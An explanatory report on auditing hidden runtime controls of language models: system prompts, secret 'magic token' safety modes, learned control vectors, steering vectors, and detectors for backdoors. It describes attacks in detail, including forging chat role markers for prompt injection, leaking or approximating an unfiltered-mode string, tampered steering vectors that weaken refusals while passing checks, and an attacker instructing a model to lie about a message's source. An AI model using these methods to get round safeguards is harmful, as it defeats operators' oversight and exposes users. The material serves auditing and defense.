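Agencies must always request four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, summary documents such as a model card or system card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. None of these has to include the system prompt, and the public gets no right to see it. An agency that decides it needs more can ask about system-level prompts, particularly instructions on what the model should do when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It can also ask which kinds of output the filters block and whether the vendor changed anything to comply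 with another country's regulations.

The memorandum also covers companies that resell or build on somebody else's model, which the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues does not. An agency can ask such a vendor to disclose any additional controls it applies to the model's output, and the memorandum gives as examples classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters. It doesn't list steering vectors or decoding-time guidance, but "additional controls" seems broad enough to include both. Vought acknowledges that what a reseller can reveal depends on how far the original developer cooperates.

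Under the memorandum, agencies should, where practicable, avoid making vendors hand over sensitive technical data "such as specific model weights". This is understandable, since few agencies could do much with the weights and vendors would resist, but an agency will usually have to take the vendor's word for which weights are in service. For some protection, agencies should make the relevant contract requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They should also consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features, but the memorandum does not require notice of every change to a prompt. National security systems are exempt. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

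The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers at least one runtime setting, the system prompt. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 7.1 of its safety and security chapter, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, commits signatories to describe, in a report to the EU's AI Office, how they intend the model to operate. The description includes the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse and "the system prompt".

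Measure 7.1 does not mention steering vectors or the other mechanisms, though a description of intended operation might have to include them. It also refers to a single "system prompt", which fits real services poorly, since Grok alone had different prompts for different products. The measure applies to the company that supplies the model, so it would not normally cover a prompt that a deployer adds later.

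### The case for keeping prompts secret

The usual security argument against publishing a system prompt is that it makes safeguards easier to get around. Zheng and colleagues' extraction experiments weaken this argument but don't refute it, because extraction takes some effort and the exact wording may still help an attacker.

Anthropic made a stronger version of the argument when it explained why it had hidden Fable's limits. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said that attackers can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said invisible safeguards could be narrower, with very few false positives. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that automated attacks improve by trial and error, and that a notice that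 a request was blocked is a much more useful signal to the attacker than a slightly worse answer.

The same essay describes the drawbacks of a silent safeguard. Users can't report false positives that they can't see, so the company loses complaints that would help it improve the safeguard. The company could also widen the restriction over time, and outsiders would notice at most a vague decline in quality. The essay also raises the question of why, if silence works better, Anthropic did not use it against cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous. In a comment below the essay, a reader wrote that after the reversal, Fable's safeguard moved them to Opus 4.8 for asking about the mathematics in a published paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

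The security argument reasonably supports concealing a safeguard's wording. It also gives some support to concealing that the safeguard acted, but the disadvantages are much greater, because a user who gets no notice cannot complain and an auditor who gets none has no particular answer to investigate. Anthropic's revised policy keeps the safeguard's details private but tells users each time it triggers. The drawback is that users see more mistakes, and the company warned Goldman to expect more false positives while it refined the system.

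Users seem to accept the security argument but still want disclosure. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people after showing them examples from the published prompts of Anthropic and xAI. Of the participants, 73% agreed that security risks were a valid concern about publishing prompts, and 57% said the same of misuse. Yet 89% wanted some transparency, including 21% who said it depended on the situation. Many of those said they would want to see the instructions when the AI gave medical, legal or financial advice, for example. Most participants used AI regularly, and 44% used it at least daily, so the figures may overstate the general public's interest.

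Far fewer people wanted to read an entire prompt. When asked what form disclosure should take, 27% chose the full text and 23% chose a summary. The full text was the most popular choice for a settings page, and a summary was the most popular for the start of a new chat. About 55% wanted information whenever the system changed. A public repository serves people who want the full text, but it does little to alert a user in the middle of a conversation that the prompt has changed since they read it.

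## Can users trigger or forge a conditioning token?

A person who reads a system prompt can see the instructions in it. A conditioning token has only the meaning that training gave it, so a company could publish one in full without revealing what it does. The reasoning levels of gpt-oss-120b are only mildly opaque, because the words "low" and "high" hint at their effect. Other designs use random strings, or learned vectors that correspond to no text.

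### How a code comes to control a model

In conditional training, trainers label example answers by the behaviour they show, add the label to the input, and train the model in the usual way to predict the answer. The model learns $p(y \mid x, b)$, the probability of an answer $y$ given the prompt $x$ and the label $b$. After training, whoever supplies the label chooses the behaviour. They can switch behaviours by changing a few characters of input, because one set of weights holds them all.

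The idea goes back to CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters from the software company Salesforce. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, put control codes in front of their training text to show where it came from, such as Wikipedia, a particular discussion forum or a collection of product reviews. The model learned

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

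where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the text, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it and $c$ is the code. Given the opening words "A knife", CTRL wrote a horror story under the code for horror and a customer review, complete with a rating, under the code for reviews.

CTRL's codes are unusually easy to audit. Most are readable words, and each corresponds to a known part of the training data, so an auditor could look up the texts that gave it its meaning. The model can also estimate which part of the data best accounts for a given passage. But a list of the codes used in training would omit some text that works the same way. Some training documents began with their web address, and CTRL learned this pattern well enough that an invented address could set the topic or even the date of the text it generated.

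### Three safety modes in one model

Salesforce meant people to type CTRL's codes, but Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, use conditional training to control safety behaviour that users are not supposed to change. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, write three answers to each of about 11,000 safety-related English prompts: a constructive one that kept to a safety policy, an unfiltered one, and a refusal. They then trained the same model on all three kinds at once, with a different random string in the system prompt for each kind. They call these strings magic tokens, although each is ordinary text that the tokenizer splits into several tokens.

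The training loss is the standard one, with the mode $b$ added to the input:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log p(y^{b} \mid x, b; \theta)$$

The sum runs over every prompt and all three modes, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Once the model is deployed, the provider's software inserts the constructive string without showing it to the user. If a filter flags a request as dangerous, the software can insert the refusing string instead. The unfiltered mode is for the company's own staff, who can use it to generate hostile material for testing.

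Si and colleagues score a safe and constructive answer as 2, a refusal as 1 and a harmful answer as 0, then convert the average to a 100-point scale. In constructive mode the model averaged 97.6 on five English test sets, against 78.3 for the original Qwen3-8B and 87.5 for the far larger DeepSeek-R1. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to defeat safety training, its score fell by only 3.8%, compared with an average of 21.5% for the other models. The company used its own scorer, but on other tests three public classifiers, combined by majority vote, also rated the constructive mode much safer than the original model.

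Changing the string changes the model's behaviour, but some strings work more reliably than others. With the constructive string, 95.8% of answers were constructive and 0.6% were harmful. The refusing string produced refusals 88.6% of the time. The unfiltered string produced harmful answers only 67.8% of the time, partly because some test prompts were innocent and gave the model little opportunity to be harmful.

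The 3.8% figure covers only hostile requests sent while the constructive string was in force. Si and colleagues did not test what happens if a user obtains the unfiltered string and types it into the chat. They did test a version of the model without its usual string, and its English score fell from 97.5 to 90.8 with a random string and to 94.0 with no system prompt. Extra refusals, which earn half marks, may account for some of that fall.

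Si and colleagues attribute this fairly safe fallback to habits inherited from Qwen3-8B. Those habits may explain much of it, but Qwen3-8B scores 78.3, so the new training seems to have added roughly 13 to 16 points even when no valid string was present. Removing the string therefore does not restore the earlier model, unlike deleting a system prompt and starting a new conversation. The provider would have to load the old weights to get Qwen3-8B back.

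### How well a secret string protects a mode

The design depends on keeping the strings secret. Si and colleagues' examples are eight characters long and use lower-case letters and digits. That allows $36^8$, or about 2.8 trillion, possible strings, which is too many for anyone to try them all through a chat window.

But an attacker may not need the exact string. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a text password that unlocks dangerous behaviour with a learned token that does the same. Altered spellings of the password, and some wrong passwords, raised the measured danger by 0.14 to 0.55 above the original model's level. A filter that corrected spelling and blocked the password did not solve the problem. On one of the three models, the sentence that normally contained the password unlocked the behaviour without it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation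 Pruning* (2026) reports that models with a planted trigger also reacted to other words, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If magic tokens behave the same way, the unfiltered string might work from the user's message as well as from the system prompt. The random-string test is somewhat reassuring because an unrelated string left the model mostly safe, but Si and colleagues did not test strings that closely resembled the real one.

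Users can often persuade a model to recite its system prompt, but this would reveal only the string in force for that user, which in a public service should be the constructive or refusing one. The unfiltered string is more likely to leak from inside the company, through an employee or a configuration file. A leak would be hard to repair because the string is trained into the weights. The company couldn't quickly change it like an ordinary password, and would need to retrain the model or rely on a filter.

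Keeping the string secret protects even less against someone who has the weights, because the unfiltered mode remains in them whichever string the software inserts. *Locket* (2025) cites earlier work in which further fine-tuning reactivated features locked behind a password. An attacker with the weights may not even need the string. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to another language when a trigger word appears. It produced the switch (mainly to French) without the word, by activating the internal features associated with the trigger.

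Si and colleagues evidently share this concern, because they did not release their three-mode model. They instead published TinyR1-S-8B, a variant that replaces the unfiltered mode with a general-purpose one. On six safety tests, 96.7% of the variant's answers were safe in constructive mode and 62.4% in general-purpose mode, compared with 70.8% for the original Qwen3-8B. The published variant is therefore less safe in general-purpose mode than the model it was built from.

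*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes replacing a secret in the prompt with a compact instruction for rearranging a small part of the weights, which would unlock the restricted abilities. Users couldn't enter this key in a prompt, but authorised users would still have to keep it secret.

### An explicit control or a hidden trigger?

A model that behaves well until it receives a secret string resembles a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Si and colleagues anticipate this comparison and reply that their tokens are "not covert triggers, but explicit, system-level instructions" for use in secure, auditable environments, and that they deliberately expose the unfiltered mode for testing.

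They are right about the intention, and a documented test mode is plainly better than a concealed one, but the mechanism is the same as a backdoor's. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, which is also a fair description of a magic token. Si and colleagues also present "stealthy" switching, which users can't see, as an advantage, so the control is visible only to the operator. To make the reply convincing, a provider would need to give auditors a register of every string and a record of when the software used each one, neither of which Si and colleagues describe.

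Without such a register, tampering would be easy to overlook. An employee could replace the constructive string with the unfiltered one without drawing attention, because both are eight characters of gibberish.

A register that looks complete could still omit a string, so an auditor would want to search the model for others. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner that does this without knowing the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger, and the scanner can extract these. It also uses distinctive patterns in the models' attention and output when the trigger is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*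 (2026) notes that the tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context or whose near misses an attacker has trained the model to ignore.

Khilar's own method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and looks for a token that stands out compared with a few harmless fine-tunes. In 14 of 14 ordinary cases on two small models, the top candidate was part of the real trigger. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor, by adding a penalty during training. The method could also easily overlook a magic token, because it discards short fragments as candidates and a tokenizer tends to cut a random string into short fragments.

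A third approach, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), recovers phrases related in meaning to the trigger, even when none of them activates the hidden behaviour. These phrases could alert an auditor to a trigger made of words, but a random string has no obvious related phrases. All three methods need access to the model's weights or internals, which an outsider with only a chat window does not have.

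### Tokens that nobody can type

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids secret strings by using tokens with no text form. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a few vectors for each of five topics that a service might restrict for children: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. The software places the chosen vectors in front of the user's words, where the model normally receives the vectors of ordinary tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, five tokens for a topic amount to about 20,500 numbers.

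Training has two parts. For a request on a restricted topic, it rewards a fixed refusal. For any other request, it rewards the model for answering as it would have without the added vectors. The second part includes the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \text{KL}\left(p^{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p^{\text{ctrl}}(\cdot \mid z_S, x)\right)$$

which measures how far the model's token probabilities with the vectors $z_S$ depart from those without them. This discourages the model from refusing everything as soon as a restriction is on.

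With four topics restricted, Llama-3.1-8B refused 100% of the requests it should have refused and 1.8% of those it should have answered. With written instructions for the same restrictions, it refused 44.5% and 13.9%. Peng and colleagues also found that vectors trained separately worked much worse in combination, because one topic's vectors could drown out another's. An auditor therefore can't assume that restrictions work together even after checking each one alone, and five topics allow 31 combinations.

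This design is easier to undo than magic tokens. Without the vectors, a new conversation runs on exactly the original model, which has no unfiltered mode trained into it. Users also can't type the vectors, because no text produces them. Similarly, in the password experiment, nothing the testers typed unlocked the version with a learned token, and near misses did not raise the danger above the original model's level.

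However, Peng and colleagues report no test in which users try to persuade the model to ignore a restriction. The model still receives the user's words alongside the vectors, so a user might weaken the vectors' effect with a clever request, without forging anything.

The drawback is reduced transparency. A person who inspects the setting sees a label such as "betting" and 20,480 numbers. The label records what the trainers intended the numbers to do, but only testing can show whether they do that and whether they also do something else. If someone replaced the vectors and kept the label, reading the setting would not reveal the change.

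### Forging the marker of who is speaking

Every chat model depends on one kind of conditioning token, the reserved tokens that mark message boundaries, because the instruction hierarchy works only if the model can identify who sent each message. In an attack called role spoofing, an attacker writes the characters of such a marker in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, hoping that the model will treat the text after it as a message from the user or the system.

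The tokenizer can turn those characters into the real reserved token, or into several ordinary tokens that spell the same thing. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much this matters. They gave agents a task in which a tool returned a planted instruction surrounded by forged markers. An attack succeeded if the agent then called the tool the attacker had named. Only the encoding of the text differed between conditions.

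Cutting a marker into pieces also makes the input longer, by 7 to 33 tokens in these tests, which could itself disturb the model. Zhan and colleagues added a control that kept the reserved tokens and cut up ordinary words elsewhere to match the length. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the planted instruction called for a harmful action. The gap is the control's rate minus the rate for ordinary pieces, in percentage points, calculated before rounding. The last column gives the same gap for attacks that steal data.

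| Model | Reserved tokens | Reserved tokens, length matched | Ordinary pieces | Gap, harmful action | Gap, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 58.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 | 0.5 |

The extra length made almost no difference. On three of the four model families, the reserved token accounted for 39 to 66 points of the attack's success. Zhan and colleagues traced its influence to the vector the model looks up for the token. When they replaced only that vector in Llama-3.1 with the vector of the most similar ordinary token, the attack worked as well as before (98.4%). A plausible explanation is that reserved markers appeared only at real message boundaries during chat training, so the model learned to treat their vectors as proof of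 a boundary.

Qwen3-8B is the exception because, when it reasons before acting, it can infer from the spelling that a new message seems to have begun. When Zhan and colleagues switched the reasoning off, the gap for harmful actions grew from 8 points to 50. An earlier experiment on the same model had found no effect, but it measured the probability of the attacker's tool call, which was already above 99% and barely changed.

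The usual fix is a tokenizer option that encodes reserved tokens as ordinary pieces when they appear in untrusted text. It covers only the tokens that a model's configuration file declares special, and many files leave out the markers around tool calls and tool results. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 of the models, such markers were still encoded as reserved tokens with the option on. Forgeries that used only these markers were weaker, but encoding the markers as reserved tokens still raised the forgeries' success rate by 9 to 20 points. The gpt-oss models do not have this weakness.

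Even after the gap in the configuration is closed, attackers who search for substitute spellings can come within 1.6 to 12.2 points of their original success rate for harmful actions. Closed commercial models, whose tokenizers treat forged markers as ordinary text, are also vulnerable. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) reports an attack that combines fake markers with text written in the style of a user. In a simple test environment, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). In a harder set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out malicious requests about as often when they arrived in a tool result (29.7%) as when the user made them directly (28.6%).

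Differences between the attacks may explain why these results seem to clash with the large gaps that Zhan and colleagues found. Zhan and colleagues kept one fixed forgery and changed its encoding, whereas Edelman and colleagues imitated a user's style as well as the markers and let the attacker insert any text without filtering. A forgery made of ordinary pieces can evidently work when the rest of the message is convincing. Training against one kind of cue may not help with the other. When Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading style, it remained vulnerable to fake markers in its own format.

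### What a log has to record

The experiment by Zhan and colleagues shows that a complete record of the text does not reveal which tokens a model received. In Qwen3, the twelve characters of one marker can be encoded as a single reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and the request, the text and the audit log look the same either way. On some models, this difference determines whether most attacks succeed. An auditor who replays the logged text on another copy of the model may also fail to reproduce an incident, because that copy's tokenizer may have different settings.

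A log of token numbers solves this, since each number corresponds to one vocabulary entry. Zhan and colleagues recommend that studies of these attacks report the numbers alongside the text. Their results cover only open-weight models run by the deployer, who controls the tokenizer and could keep such a log. A customer of a hosted service usually sends text and has to trust the provider about how it was converted to tokens.

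Learned vectors like those in *MOSAIC* have no entry in the ordinary vocabulary, so the log would have to identify the exact vectors as well as the token numbers. For magic tokens, a text log contains the string, but the string could then also leak from the log. If the provider records only the name of the mode, the auditor has to trust the provider that the name matches the string.

Designers face a similar conflict when they choose between a reserved token and an ordinary string for a code. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025), an access-control scheme, uses ordinary strings as keys partly because adding the keys to the vocabulary would expose them in the tokenizer's files. That exposure would help an auditor. Anyone who downloads a model can list its reserved tokens and ask what each one does, but no file lists the ordinary strings that training has given a special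 meaning.

Even a perfect token log can't show which source the model treated a message as coming from. The provider's software knows the true source of every message, so Edelman and colleagues compared that with the source the model seemed to assign. Asking the model worked until the attacker added an instruction to lie about the source. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, was more reliable. It estimated at each token whether the model was treating the text as a tool result, and in their tests it separated clean conversations from successful forgeries almost perfectly. The probe runs on the provider's side because it needs the activations, and it can't detect a malicious instruction that doesn't impersonate anyone.

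## What can be checked about a steering vector before and during use?

Even a perfect log of token IDs would not show a steering vector, because the software adds the vector to the model's activations after the text has been converted to tokens. Anthropic named steering vectors among the methods it had planned to use silently on Claude Fable 5. An auditor would have to get the vector from the provider, and it would be a list of several thousand numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them.

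### Making and adding a vector

The usual recipe needs only contrasting examples and subtraction. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used it to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading level of summaries. For each property they prepared 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in that property. They ran the model on both texts of each pair, recorded the residual stream after a chosen layer $k$ at the last token, and averaged the differences:

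$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_k(x_i^{+}) - h_k(x_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is the text that shows the property and $x_i^{-}$ shows its opposite. Whatever the two texts share, such as their subject, largely cancels out. During generation, the software adds this vector after layer $k$ at strength $\alpha$.

In a toy model, the residual stream holds two numbers instead of thousands. Its activations average (3, 5) when it refuses a request and (1, 5) when it complies, so subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector (2, 0). The later layers use the first number as the score for refusing minus the score for complying. A borderline request that produces (−1, 4) has a gap of −1 between the scores, so the model refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 27%. Adding the vector at strength 1 changes the activations to (1, 4), which raises the gap to +1 and the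 chance of refusing to $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. Adding it at strength −1 instead would cut the chance of refusing to about 5%.

The setting therefore includes the sign, strength, layer and choice of tokens as well as the vector. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a Microsoft safeguard against instructions that attackers hide in emails or web pages an AI agent may read. At three layers, the software subtracts a vector from the activations for text that came from a tool, but leaves those for the system prompt and the user's words unchanged. To confirm that the vector controlled the behaviour, Russinovich also ran it with the sign reversed, and the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 13.5% to 55.8%. An employee could seriously damage a safeguard like this by changing one character in a configuration file, and a record that listed only the vector would not show the change.

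### What the label is worth

When a steering vector of 4,096 numbers is labelled "politeness", the label is a claim about what the vector does. Until recently, the main ways to check that claim were to look at the examples used to make the vector, if the maker had supplied them, or to steer a model with it and read the answers.

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) describe a third way to check a vector. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take in a vector and write short texts that produce activations pointing in the same direction in the original model. An AI judge then read eight of these texts and picked the vector's concept from ten descriptions. It was right for 95.8% of 334 vectors for textual concepts and 83.7% of 119 vectors for personality and behaviour, compared with 10% for guessing.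 When the judge read the steered model's answers instead, it did worse on textual concepts (85.6%) and slightly better on personality and behaviour (86.8%).

Auditors who distrust the reading model but have the original model can also run the original on the texts and measure how closely its activations match the vector.

All these vectors had accurate labels, though, and the right answer was always among the ten choices, whereas an auditor who suspects a false label has no such list. A vector that mostly does what its label says, but has a smaller harmful component, might well produce texts that match the label. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues applied the method to small weight add-ons that contained a planted trigger, 69% of the texts named the trigger if it was a word such as "Norway", but none did if it was a three-digit code.

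Working backwards from a model's answers to the vector is harder, and Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that it is impossible in principle. For small changes, steering with a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ shifts the logits by roughly $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of each logit's sensitivity to each number in the residual stream. If some direction $u$ leaves the logits unchanged ($Ju = 0$), then $v$ and $v + u$ give the same answers, so no amount of questioning could tell them apart.

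The argument holds only approximately, and only if such directions exist. In the main experiment, adding random directions of length 1 to steering vectors on two models produced almost no change in five traits. This is weaker support than it looks, because a vector made by subtracting activations can be much longer than that, so the added directions may have been too small to matter. Another experiment compared vectors from two extraction methods. In one case the two vectors pointed in clearly opposed directions and still gave similar results, but this would also happen if neither had much effect.

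In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. An auditor who rebuilds a provider's vector from new examples should therefore expect different numbers even if the provider has been honest. To reproduce the provider's exact vector, the auditor needs the original texts and the same model version and layer.

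### Does the vector work, and at what cost?

Ostermann and colleagues gave difference-based steering a plus for reliability, but Braun's results are hard to reconcile with that rating. Braun tested Llama-2-7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average for many behaviours, but its effect varied from question to question. Earlier studies had also found cases where it pushed the answer the wrong way.

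Two measurements made before deployment predicted how reliable a vector would be. The first is how closely the individual differences $h_k(x_i^{+}) - h_k(x_i^{-})$ agree in direction. If they point in many directions, their average represents none of them well. The second is how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate along the finished vector. Anyone who has the model and the examples can easily compute both, and a provider could reasonably publish them with the vector.

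Strength also matters, because a vector that passes every test at strength 1 could fail badly at 3. Braun and colleagues tested steering on 13 models and found that moderate strengths changed the sentiment of summaries smoothly. Above a strength of about 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the requested tone, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Toxicity hardly changed until the strength reached 2, when the text was already breaking down.

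Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering, and it has usually performed better. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answers while still answering the question. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) reports that steering methods lagged behind simple prompts, but two 2026 papers report exceptions. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a steering method that beats prompting on two parts of AxBench, though on one of them the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that simple baselines can also be beaten by steering with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many separate features, often with a recognisable meaning. That paper chose the best strength for each feature from a range, whereas the prompts had no setting to tune, so the comparison somewhat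 favours steering.

AxBench provides little evidence on whether a steered model can still perform its task. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A developer types a request such as "be funny", and the tool generates contrasting examples, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them and returns a short list of features with values. Sprejer and colleagues combined 14 such requests with 171 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test. An AI judge scored the behaviour and coherence of each answer, each out of 5, and accuracy is given as a percentage.

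| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1 | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5 |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2 | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9 |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9 | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0 |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points on the 8B Llama model and 13 on the 70B. In the worst case, steering the 8B model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 24.7%. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance, though it moved the 70B model's behaviour score by only 0.02, which partly explains why it preserved accuracy. A lower steering strength might also have reduced accuracy less. In the summary experiments, a moderate vector combined with a matching prompt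 gave the best trade-off between control and quality.

The readable feature names in Auto Steer's output make it look easier to audit than a raw vector, but the names may be wrong. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Goodfire's automatically generated labels are unreliable for many features, and they did not rely on the labels to interpret their own results.

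### Harmless vectors and harmful requests

In the toy model, suppose a developer makes a vector for tidier formatting and gets (−1, 3). The second number makes the formatting tidier. The first is an unintended result of the examples used to make the vector, but it lowers the gap between refusing and complying by 1. For a request that the model used to refuse 73% of the time, the gap falls to zero, so the model now refuses it half the time.

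Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found this in real models in *Steering Externalities*. They built two vectors from harmless data, as a developer might. The first encouraged compliance and came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. The second encouraged JSON output and came from 400 examples with and without a request for JSON. They then sent 400 harmful requests from a standard test set to three steered models, without disguising them.

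The compliance vector raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B fulfilled from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was tiny, since the model had refused only 2% of harmless requests without it. It isn't very surprising that a vector made to suppress refusals also suppresses warranted ones. The JSON result is more worrying because that vector has no obvious connection with safety. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 0% to 11.5%.

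Xiong and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the first few words of the answer. Steering changed the model's token probabilities most at the very start, where a safety-trained model usually begins its refusal. A model that has already opened a JSON object is past that point and tends to continue with the answer. Their JSON setting is also hard to log because the software recalculates the strength for each token from the current activations, so an auditor would need the formula rather than a single number.

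Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for a range of traits on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests, on their own and with two simple attack templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without the templates, the change was usually less than 15 points, so a test that uses only plain harmful requests would tend to underestimate the effect.

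A vector's label was a poor guide to the direction of its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models easier to attack, as one might guess, but steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights made them refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

A calculation on the vector did much better. Other researchers had found that adding or removing a particular direction in the residual stream makes a model refuse or comply. Li and colleagues measured how closely each steering vector lined up with this refusal direction. Under one of the attacks, the alignment explained at least 85% of the variation in steering's effect on five of the six models, but almost none on the smallest. Before running any harmful requests, an auditor with access to the model could use this measurement to decide which vectors need the most testing.

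Checking a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction is more useful for identifying a risky vector than for making it safe. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average effect on attack success shrank by only about 15 to 25% on most models. Refusal probably depends on more than one direction, and later layers may restore some of the removed part.

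Because people share ready-made vectors, deliberate tampering is a risk as well as accidents. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, June 2026) showed that a tampered vector can weaken a model's refusals while still passing checks on harmless inputs and matching the vector recomputed from the texts supplied with it.

Showing that a downloaded vector produces the advertised style is poor evidence that it is safe. The tester has to send harmful requests with the vector on and off, at the layer and strength the deployer will use. The test should also include automated attacks, since they exposed larger effects than plain requests did. Building a second vector from independently written examples would also help. Its numbers will differ from the supplier's even without tampering, but a large difference in how often the model refuses would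 be suspicious. Removing the component along the refusal direction closed about 82% of the gap between tampered and clean vectors. It had a much smaller effect on ordinary vectors, presumably because the tampering had concentrated its effect in that direction.

Xiong and colleagues advise developers to treat a steering vector like a software patch and repeat the safety tests whenever the vector, the layers it is applied to, or its strength changes. A service that adjusts strength continuously would need tests across the whole range of strengths it uses.

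### What users can still do

Users can't remove a steering vector through a prompt, but the vector can help an attacker who has no access to it. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, the attackers saw only the model's answers. One automated attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector.

Users can also resist steering through the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics and added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting. The share of answers in which the model openly restarted and improved rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. This is a weak bypass, since most answers stayed off course, but it needs no technical skill.

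The best evidence about steering as a safeguard comes from tests against attackers who know it is there. Wu reports that vectors trained to suppress a concept resisted prompt-based attacks that defeated written instructions to do the same. Russinovich's tests of CounterSteer were much more extensive. On a standard set of agent tasks, it cut the rate of successful attacks on five models from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, and the models kept 93–100% of their usefulness on tasks without an attack. An attacker that rewrote its messages over six rounds in response to the defended agent succeeded more often, but CounterSteer still cut its success rate from 67% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. More rounds might have raised the success rates against the defended models.

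The safeguard worked better against attacks that changed the agent's action than against those that changed a detail of it. Hidden instructions to take a different action mostly failed, and a search through many wordings beat the safeguard in 3 of 18 cases. Attacks that kept the legitimate action but changed a detail, such as a value the agent would submit, succeeded in 13 of 18. Russinovich found that the model determines such details as it writes them, after the point where the safeguard acts. The same attack succeeded in 1 of 18 cases against a defence that retrained the weights, so steering doesn't yet replace training here.

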